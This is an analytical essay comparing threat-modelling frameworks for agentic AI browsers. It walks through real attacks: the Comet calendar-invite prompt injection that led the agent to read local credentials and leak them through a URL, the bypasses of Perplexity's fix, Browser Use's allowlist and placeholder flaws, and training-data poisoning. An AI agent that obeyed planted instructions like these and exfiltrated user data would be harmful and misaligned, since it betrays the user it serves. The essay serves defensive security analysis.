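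At least one hostile page has reached a training set. Nepenthes is software that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that Common Crawl had collected 53 pages from one such maze in 2025. One of those pages reached FineWeb, the collection of web text that Hu and colleagues used to train their models. This shows that the usual filters let some hostile material through, although one page of nonsense does not create a backdoor.

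Developers could filter comments separately from the main text or give less weight to sites where anyone can post. Graf and colleagues also tested having a language model rewrite web pages before training. This removed the gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. Google recommends recording each dataset's source and every change to it, so that a developer who later discovers poison can work out which models it affected.

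### Memorised training data

Private information can also leak out of a model's training data. Models sometimes memorise and repeat passages, including names and addresses. An attacker may also be able to work out that a particular person's data was in the training set without recovering the text. Filtering exact copies out of the model's output may not be enough, according to research that Google cites.

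If the vendor trained on the holiday conversation, a future model might reveal part of the user's personnel record to someone else. For that to happen, the vendor's filters would have to miss the record, the model would have to memorise it, and someone would have to get the model to repeat it. Google's examples concern AI models in general, so they do not show how likely this is for browser conversations.

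Agents increase the privacy risk because they read much more than their users type. A request to add Barcelona's holidays to a calendar contains nothing private, but the conversation may include everything on the calendar page, such as colleagues' names and the dates they will be away. Those colleagues may not know that an agent has read their entries, in which case they have had no chance to object to the entries being used in training.

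Developers can remove some private information before training. Google suggests removing anything that looks like a credit card number but keeping names in public data, so that the model can answer questions about public figures. An internal personnel number is harder to recognise because its format may be unique to one employer. Developers who train on user data without proper consent may have to retrain or withdraw the model.

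### Retention and training policies

An agentic browser can leave several copies of the same information, and a vendor may keep each for a different length of time. Application logs can store an entire interaction, including data from connected tools, according to Google. For the personnel number in the holiday task, a user would need answers to these questions:

| Copy | What the vendor's policy should make clear |
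|---|---|
| Conversation shown to the user | Whether deleting it also deletes the server's copy, and when |
| Application log | Whether it includes page text and screenshots, and how long the vendor keeps them |
| Agent memory | Whether an entry remains after the user deletes the conversation it came from |
| Browsing history | Whether the vendor has a copy, and whether the agent can still use it after the user clears the local one |
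| Training set | Whether the vendor uses conversations by default, and whether opting out covers the pages the agent read |

Deleting chats after a month protects users less if the agent has already saved the important parts to memory. Excluding browsing history from training also may not cover a page the agent copied into the conversation.

Short retention periods also make attacks harder to investigate. If the agent adds a stranger to W3C's calendar in December because of a line it read in June, the user needs the June log to find the cause. The vendor could delete the page text but keep its address, the time and the resulting memory entry. That would be enough to trace the entry to the Catalan website without keeping the personnel record.

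## Why analysts use layers, and other ways to divide the browser

An investigator tracing the December calendar entry back to a page the agent read in June has to go through the browser tools, the model and the agent's memory. Google's original map has no component for memory, and Onofri's diagram shows the browser tools as a single box. Layers could still make a search for threats more complete, show where a risk begins and where to treat it, help divide the work between companies, and give testers a plan, though some of these claims are better supported than others.

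### Layers as a checklist

A team that checks the application, model, infrastructure and data in turn is less likely to forget one of them. This helps most with parts that users never see, such as the documents used to train the holiday agent's model. None of Trail of Bits' four trust zones contains those documents, so an analyst who worked only from the zones could easily overlook a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues trained, which needs no planted text on a page.

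A checklist doesn't help with anything missing from it. A team could work through all twelve SAIF components without considering the session cookie, the browsing history or the user's files, and might stop looking because it had finished the list.

Some evidence suggests that fixed categories make gaps easier to see. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers, mostly on the security of AI agents, and sorted them by the point of attack. Seventeen dealt with untrusted content reaching the agent, while only two dealt with the supply chain that delivers its tools. Of the twelve defences the review compared, eleven at least partly controlled how the agent uses tools, but none protected its memory. Someone reading the papers one by one could easily have missed the lack of memory protection. However, a single analyst did the sorting, and another might count differently.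 The categories also weren't layers, so the review supports using fixed categories in general more than it supports using these layers.

### Introduced, exposed and mitigated

SAIF describes fifteen risks and places each one on the map three times. Google says a risk is introduced in the components where people, processes or systems could bring it in, exposed where someone could recognise or encounter it, and mitigated where an organisation can address it. "Exposed" here means that the problem becomes visible, which can happen in a component far from its cause.

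| Risk | Introduced | Exposed | Mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model, which can confuse instructions with data | Input handling and the model | Input and output filters; training, tuning and evaluation |
| Rogue actions | Where an agent or plugin joins the system | The application in use, when model output triggers an unintended action | Output handling, minimal permissions and, if necessary, human oversight |
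| Data poisoning | Anywhere from the data's source to its storage | Data filtering, training, and later the model's behaviour | Data cleaning, access controls and integrity checks, mostly early in development |
| Theft of the model | Storage and serving | Storage and serving | Storage and serving |

Dividing the system into layers works well for data poisoning. Users may notice the problem only when the finished model misbehaves, and a team that looked no further would blame the model. With a separate data layer, the team can trace the problem to the training data, where filtering could have removed the poisoned page before training.

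It also shows that most risks span more than one layer. If one matches Google's wording to its own components, only five of the fifteen risks have all three stages within a single layer: theft of the model, tampering with a deployed model, reverse engineering through queries, insecure plugins and insecure model output. Understanding or treating any of the other ten requires looking in at least two layers.

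The planted line on the Catalan page fits two entries, which recommend different remedies. The entry for prompt injection locates the cause in the model and recommends filters and training. It does not account for the person who edited the page or the tool that fetched it. The entry for rogue actions locates the cause in the decision to connect an agent and recommends minimal permissions for the agent. A browser maker that looked up only prompt injection would miss the advice most likely to protect the personnel record.

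### Dividing the work between companies

Layers can help a browser maker decide what to leave to its model supplier. Google's remedies for prompt injection fall fairly clearly into those for companies that create models and those for companies that use them. Only a company with access to the model's weights can retrain it, but the browser maker can filter the model's input and limit what the agent may do.

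Infrastructure is harder to divide this way. When Trail of Bits audited Comet, Perplexity's servers hosted the chat and agent sessions, and later tests ran Comet on models from Anthropic and Google. When Comet runs on another company's model, both Perplexity and that company have servers that handle the user's page text. Assigning "infrastructure" to the model creator would leave Perplexity's servers without an owner in the threat model.

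A plan with columns for only the creator and the consumer would leave out work that belongs to neither company. Chromium's developers fix the browser engine, and SPIDES depends on website operators to label their pages. The operators of W3C's human-resources system could require anyone changing a record to log in again first, which would limit a hijacked agent in any browser.

### OWASP's four groups of tests

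OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released version 1 of its *AI Testing Guide* on 26 November. The guide sorts repeatable tests into application, model, infrastructure and data layers. It covers trustworthiness as well as security, so testers also look for bias and false statements. In December, OWASP's repository had 32 tests: 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for the infrastructure and 5 for the data.

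OWASP's repository includes a SAIF diagram and uses its layer names, but it often puts a threat in a different layer than Google does. The table compares the titles of OWASP's tests with the layer where Google says each risk is mainly introduced.

| Threat | Google's layer | OWASP's test group |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Model | Application |
| Flaws in plugins | Application | Infrastructure |
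| Overloading the service | Application, and partly the model | Infrastructure |
| Poisoned training data | Data and infrastructure | Model, with a separate infrastructure test for fine-tuning |
| Copying a model through queries | Application | Application |

Some of this is understandable, because Google is looking for the weak component, whereas a tester needs somewhere to start, and the application is the easiest place to try a prompt injection. But a browser maker that took its controls from Google and its tests from OWASP could have one team finding prompt injections and another responsible for them, each believing it had covered its own layer. A colleague can't tell much from a layer name without knowing which guide it comes from.

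A single attack can also span several groups. Suppose a planted instruction makes the holiday agent send the personnel record to another site. Going by their titles, OWASP's tests for indirect prompt injection, capability misuse and runtime exfiltration would all apply, and each is in a different group. Three testers who each checked one step might not cover the whole attack, but a tester who started with a planted page and watched for data leaving the browser would.

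### Attacks that cross the layers

An attack can cross components that different teams own. In the holiday task, the fetching tool correctly returns the Catalan page. The model resists 99 injections in 100, which meets its target. The form tool types exactly the text the model specifies, and W3C's system accepts a request from a logged-in user. Every component could pass its own review, and an attack could still get from the planted line to the personnel record.

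Layers also don't show which components trust which. In the BragJack attacks, a malicious extension took control of the browser's built-in assistant. Both were application software, so a layer diagram would put them side by side with no line between them. The important difference was who had written each one, and sorting components by kind leaves that out.

Defenders of layers can reply that analysts don't have to stop at sorting. They can also draw the data flows over the layers, as Onofri begins to do when he marks three connections to the outside, and add a boundary wherever the two ends of a flow deserve different levels of trust. This answers much of the objection, because a team that drew an arrow from the Catalan page through the model to W3C's system could see the route and make someone responsible for it.

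But a diagram can show flows only between the components it includes. If it has no component for the user's files, nobody will draw an arrow from them. If all the browser tools share one box, an attack that reads from one site and writes to another enters and leaves the same box. Once the missing components are added, an analyst finds the attack mainly by drawing the flows and the boundaries they cross. The layers remain useful for checking that nothing is missing and for sorting the results.

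### MAESTRO's seven layers

Another approach is to use more layers. In *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) found that earlier methods concentrated on attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned data. To also cover attacks arriving in web content, they chose MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a seven-layer framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The table shows how they applied each layer to a browsing agent, with an example from their list of threats.

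| MAESTRO layer | In a browsing agent | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | The language model and any model that reads screenshots | A page makes the model ignore its instructions |
| Data operations | Page content, screenshots, cookies and stored excerpts | An altered login page sends the password elsewhere |
| Agent frameworks | The agent's loop, prompt templates and list of tools | The model uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
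| Deployment and infrastructure | Browser instances, sandboxes and servers | A malicious page breaks out of its container |
| Evaluation and observability | Logs, action records and saved screenshots | A saved screenshot shows engineers the user's card number |
| Security and compliance | Stored credentials, lists of allowed sites and filters | An attacker copies the credential store |
| Agent ecosystem | Other agents and shared knowledge | A rogue agent copies the pages that others send it |

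For a browser, this is a clear improvement on SAIF's original map because it includes cookies, page content and logs. The logs might still contain a copy of the personnel number long after the task.

The layers overlap, however. A cookie belongs to data operations, but Mudryi and colleagues count its theft as a threat to security and compliance. MAESTRO describes the security and compliance layer as vertical because it runs through the others, so it is closer to a list of duties than to a group of similar components. MAESTRO's ecosystem layer includes users and the real-world setting, but the version for browsing agents covers only collaboration between agents. That version lists a hostile website's text under data operations and omits the person who wrote it.

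The paper lists 32 threats and rates each by combining likelihood and impact. These ratings are the researchers' own estimates, and some now look outdated. In May 2025, the researchers rated both threats to an agent's memory "low", but fourteen months later MemGhost planted false memories in most of its background tests.

Mudryi and colleagues accept that attacks cross layers. They trace a planted string from the page data to the model, which makes the agent's software issue harmful tool calls. The browser carries out these calls, misleading logs may hide them, and stolen cookies then give the attacker access elsewhere. They conclude that analysts should treat the seven layers as interdependent, which in practice means drawing an attack's path across the layers.

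### The flaws in Browser Use

The paper's strongest evidence comes from Browser Use, an open-source agent that had more than 60,000 GitHub stars at the time. The researchers chose it partly because they could read its code, unlike that of commercial rivals such as OpenAI's Operator, and they found two serious flaws in it.

The more severe one, CVE-2025-47241, was in the code that limited the agent to a list of allowed websites. The code treated the part of the address before a colon as the site's name, but a web address can also contain a username and password, separated by a colon, before the real site. If an attacker put an allowed site's name where the username goes, the check would approve the address and the browser would open a different destination, such as a private service on the user's computer. The researchers rated this flaw 9.3 out of 10, and version 0.1.45 fixed it.

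The other flaw, rated 8.8, let an attacker steal passwords that the model never saw. Browser Use gave the model placeholders and replaced them with the real passwords when it carried out the model's instructions. The researchers planted instructions in a GitHub issue to collect the placeholders and submit them to the researchers' website, then asked the agent to read the issue. Browser Use would fill in the real passwords before sending them. Someone reviewing only the placeholder system might well have approved it, since it did keep the passwords from the model.

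Mudryi and colleagues partly blame the order of the prompt. Page text came near the end, and the beginning and end of a long input tend to influence models more than the middle. They cite earlier research for this tendency and don't test whether moving the text would have helped.

Neither flaw shows that MAESTRO finds threats other methods miss. The researchers found both flaws by reading the code and don't credit the framework. The faulty list of sites was in the browser tools, yet the paper leaves tool protection out of its recommendations on the grounds that ordinary application security covers it. The paper also sorts its defences by stage of attack rather than by MAESTRO layer, separating measures that keep an attacker out from those that limit the damage afterwards.

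### Boundaries between pairs of components

Chen and colleagues start from the connections. They look for places where assumptions about integrity, confidentiality or permission might fail, and find seven, each between a pair:

- User and agent: the agent may misunderstand an ambiguous request.
- Content and agent: a web page or tool result may influence what the agent does next.
- Planning and execution: an unpredictable plan turns into an action with real effects.
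- Agent and tool: a tool may do more than its description suggests.
- Runtime and host: the software running the tools can reach the computer's files, network and credentials.
- Memory and future sessions: text saved today may influence the agent later.
- Supply chain and organisation: tools and plugins arrive from outside developers.

A separate list covers what the agent could affect, such as files, browser sessions and cloud accounts. The separation is useful because one tool call may cross a single boundary and still reach several of them.

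Chen and colleagues demonstrate their approach on a coding agent that reads a planted instruction in a GitHub issue, copies the developer's cloud credentials and sends them to an attacker. An analyst who classified this only by type of attack would call it indirect prompt injection and recommend better filters or training. Chen and colleagues identify three other failures: nobody had limited the agent to the project's folder, nobody had checked where its tool server came from, and the logs didn't link the step that read the credentials to the request that sent them out.

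Their reading is more useful, but the comparison is not entirely fair. They wrote both readings themselves, and a competent analyst who called the attack prompt injection could still ask why the agent was able to read the credentials, since SAIF's entry for rogue actions recommends minimal permissions. The comparison also depends as much on stages of development, such as deployment and operations, as on the seven boundaries.

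The boundaries need some changes to fit a browser. Every website counts as "content", so copying data from one site to another crosses no boundary between them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that browser agents work under different trust assumptions and that some of their own conclusions may need adapting. They also leave out training-time poisoning, which SAIF includes.

Their claim that no existing benchmark tests attacks across more than one boundary at once seems too strong, since a test that plants text on a page and waits for a harmful tool call already involves both the content and execution boundaries. It is easier to accept their narrower finding that none of the ten benchmarks they examined measured whether an agent exceeded its declared permissions or how quickly a system recovered from an attack.

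Chen and colleagues return to layers when they move from finding problems to arranging defences. They propose five layers, each covering one or more of the boundaries. For example, a layer of fixed policy checks protects the step from planning to execution and the step from agent to tool. No deployed system yet has all five. The proposed design suggests that an analyst can use boundaries to find weak connections and layers to organise controls.

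### A calendar invite to Comet

These divisions can be applied to a real attack on Comet, which Zenity disclosed in March 2026 as part of its PleaseFix research. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a meeting invite that looked like an ordinary job interview, with the attacker's instructions so far down the description that few people would scroll to them. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent read the whole invite and followed the instructions to an outside website, which presented the search for a local file as part of accepting the meeting. Comet opened the user's folders, found a file of test credentials and loaded a web address containing what it had read, which sent the credentials to the researchers.

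Most of these steps are normal. Calendars let organisers write long descriptions, web addresses often carry data, and an ordinary browser opens local files when the user enters their path. Comet would also open them if the user asked it to, which Zenity Labs doesn't consider a breach. The danger came from letting the agent decide when a task required opening local files. TechRepublic's *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files* reports that Zenity's Michael Bargury said Perplexity had not restricted the agent's access to the file system.

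The researchers used their own accounts to refine the invite until it worked with many different requests. They don't give a success rate, so the demonstration shows that the route existed but not how often an attacker would have succeeded.

The placements in this table are inferences from each division's definitions.

| Step | Four layers and browser tools | Trail of Bits' zones | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
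| Comet reads the invite | Web content passes through the browser tools to the model | Browsing origin to chat context (INJECTION) | Data operations, then the foundation model |
| Comet opens the attacker's site and reads more instructions | Model to browser tools to web, and back | Chat context to external network, and back (INJECTION again) | The agent framework calls a tool, the browser in the infrastructure layer opens the site, and its text enters data operations |
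| Comet opens folders and reads a file | Browser tools, but the files have no component | No zone for local files; most like CTX_IN | The same route, with the file now in data operations |
| Comet loads an address containing the credentials | Browser tools to web | Chat context to external network (CTX_OUT) | The agent framework and infrastructure, where a security and compliance rule should intervene |
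| In one run, Comet gives a warning afterwards | Application | No transfer between zones | Evaluation and observability |

The local file is the hardest item to place in the later four zones. It isn't a website, so it doesn't belong to a browsing origin, and it wasn't part of the chat context until Comet read it. Trail of Bits' audit of Comet had used only two zones, one of which was the user's computer, and the file would clearly have belonged there. An analyst using the four zones would need to add the computer as a fifth.

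MAESTRO puts both the file's contents, once the agent has read them, and the attacker's text in its "data operations" layer. The diagram therefore does not separate the most private data in the attack from the least trustworthy.

The warning is easy to overlook in a data-flow diagram. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser*, a companion post for a general audience, stresses that Comet detected the problem but could not stop in time, and in the background run the user saw no warning. Only MAESTRO has a layer for detecting what the agent has done. That layer would at least prompt an analyst to ask whether the warning could arrive before the data leaves.

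### Where each division would put the fix

Zenity names three causes: poor separation of the user's commands from untrusted input, unrestricted access to local files, and actions without the user's explicit approval. A browser maker could work on any of them, and how it divides the browser influences which one it notices.

| Division | What it reveals | What it hides | Where it would place the fix |
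|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers and browser tools | The model may obey the invite, and the agent has more power than the task needs | The user's files, and the stranger who wrote the invite | Filters and training for the model; minimal permissions for the browser tools |
| Trail of Bits' zones | Hostile text and private data meet in a chat context that can send both out | Local files, unless the analyst adds a zone | The transfers into and out of the chat context |
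| MAESTRO | Missing rules about where the agent may go, and a warning that comes too late | Who wrote the text in data operations | Rules in security and compliance, enforced by the browser |
| Chen and colleagues' boundaries | The agent's software can reach the computer's files | The difference between the calendar and the attacker's site, since both are content | Between planning and execution, and between the runtime and the host |

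Perplexity's main fix was a rule in Comet's code that stops the agent from opening local files, whatever the model outputs. The user can still open them. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often, which is a weaker measure because it relies more on the model and the user. The code rule applies at the browser-tool execution boundary. Chen and colleagues' division helps an analyst identify that boundary most directly, because it lists the computer's files as something the agent's software can reach. An analyst can also identify it with SAIF by looking up rogue actions as well as prompt injection.

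Trail of Bits' extended same-origin rule would have stopped the attack earlier. After reading the invite, the agent could have contacted only the calendar's site, which is all it needs to accept a meeting, so it would never have reached the attacker's instructions about local files. The rule would also have protected the other appointments in the calendar, which Perplexity's rule does not. However, it would prevent the agent from opening a harmless agenda linked from an invite.

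Perplexity's rule blocked access to local files, but the agent could still be persuaded to misuse its other access. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* describes a second attack in the same disclosure, in which the agent misused a password manager that the user had allowed it to operate. The rule would not have prevented that attack, which didn't depend on reading local files. Help Net Security says that Perplexity addressed the underlying problem in the browser before the disclosure, but doesn't explain how.

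Even a check in the right place can be bypassed. Zenity Labs reported the file attack on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity issued its first fix on 23 January. Four days later, the researchers found the "view-source:" bypass. Perplexity issued another patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked, though Zenity's August research also included the ".pdf" bypass.

Browser Use had made a similar mistake with its list of allowed sites. In both products, the developers had put a fixed rule between the model and the browser, where one belongs under several of these divisions, but the rule gave the wrong result for some addresses that the browser would open. No diagram would have shown this error, so a tester has to try unusual addresses, or the developer can give the agent no tool for opening files, as OpenAI did with Atlas.

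### Which division finds more threats

None of these works tests whether analysts find more threats with one division than with another. Google and OWASP publish frameworks, Mudryi and colleagues apply one, and Chen and colleagues illustrate theirs with a single incident. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) criticised earlier approaches to AI threat modelling as untested with real users and real design problems.

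That paper takes another approach, which starts with the assets worth protecting. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) also argues for this approach, now that AI agents can act through other software on a user's behalf. For Comet, an analyst might list the user's credentials and then ask how each could leave the computer. The analysis would include the local file from the start, whichever layer or zone it belonged to. But this approach depends on a good list of assets, just as a layered analysis depends on a good list of components.

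The Comet case cannot show which division best helps analysts find attacks, because anyone who already knows how an attack works can trace it through almost any diagram. A fairer test would give several teams the same unreleased browser and the same amount of time, but assign each team a different division. Each team would list the attacks it thought possible. Researchers would then compare the lists with the attacks that outsiders later carried out successfully, and count the false alarms.
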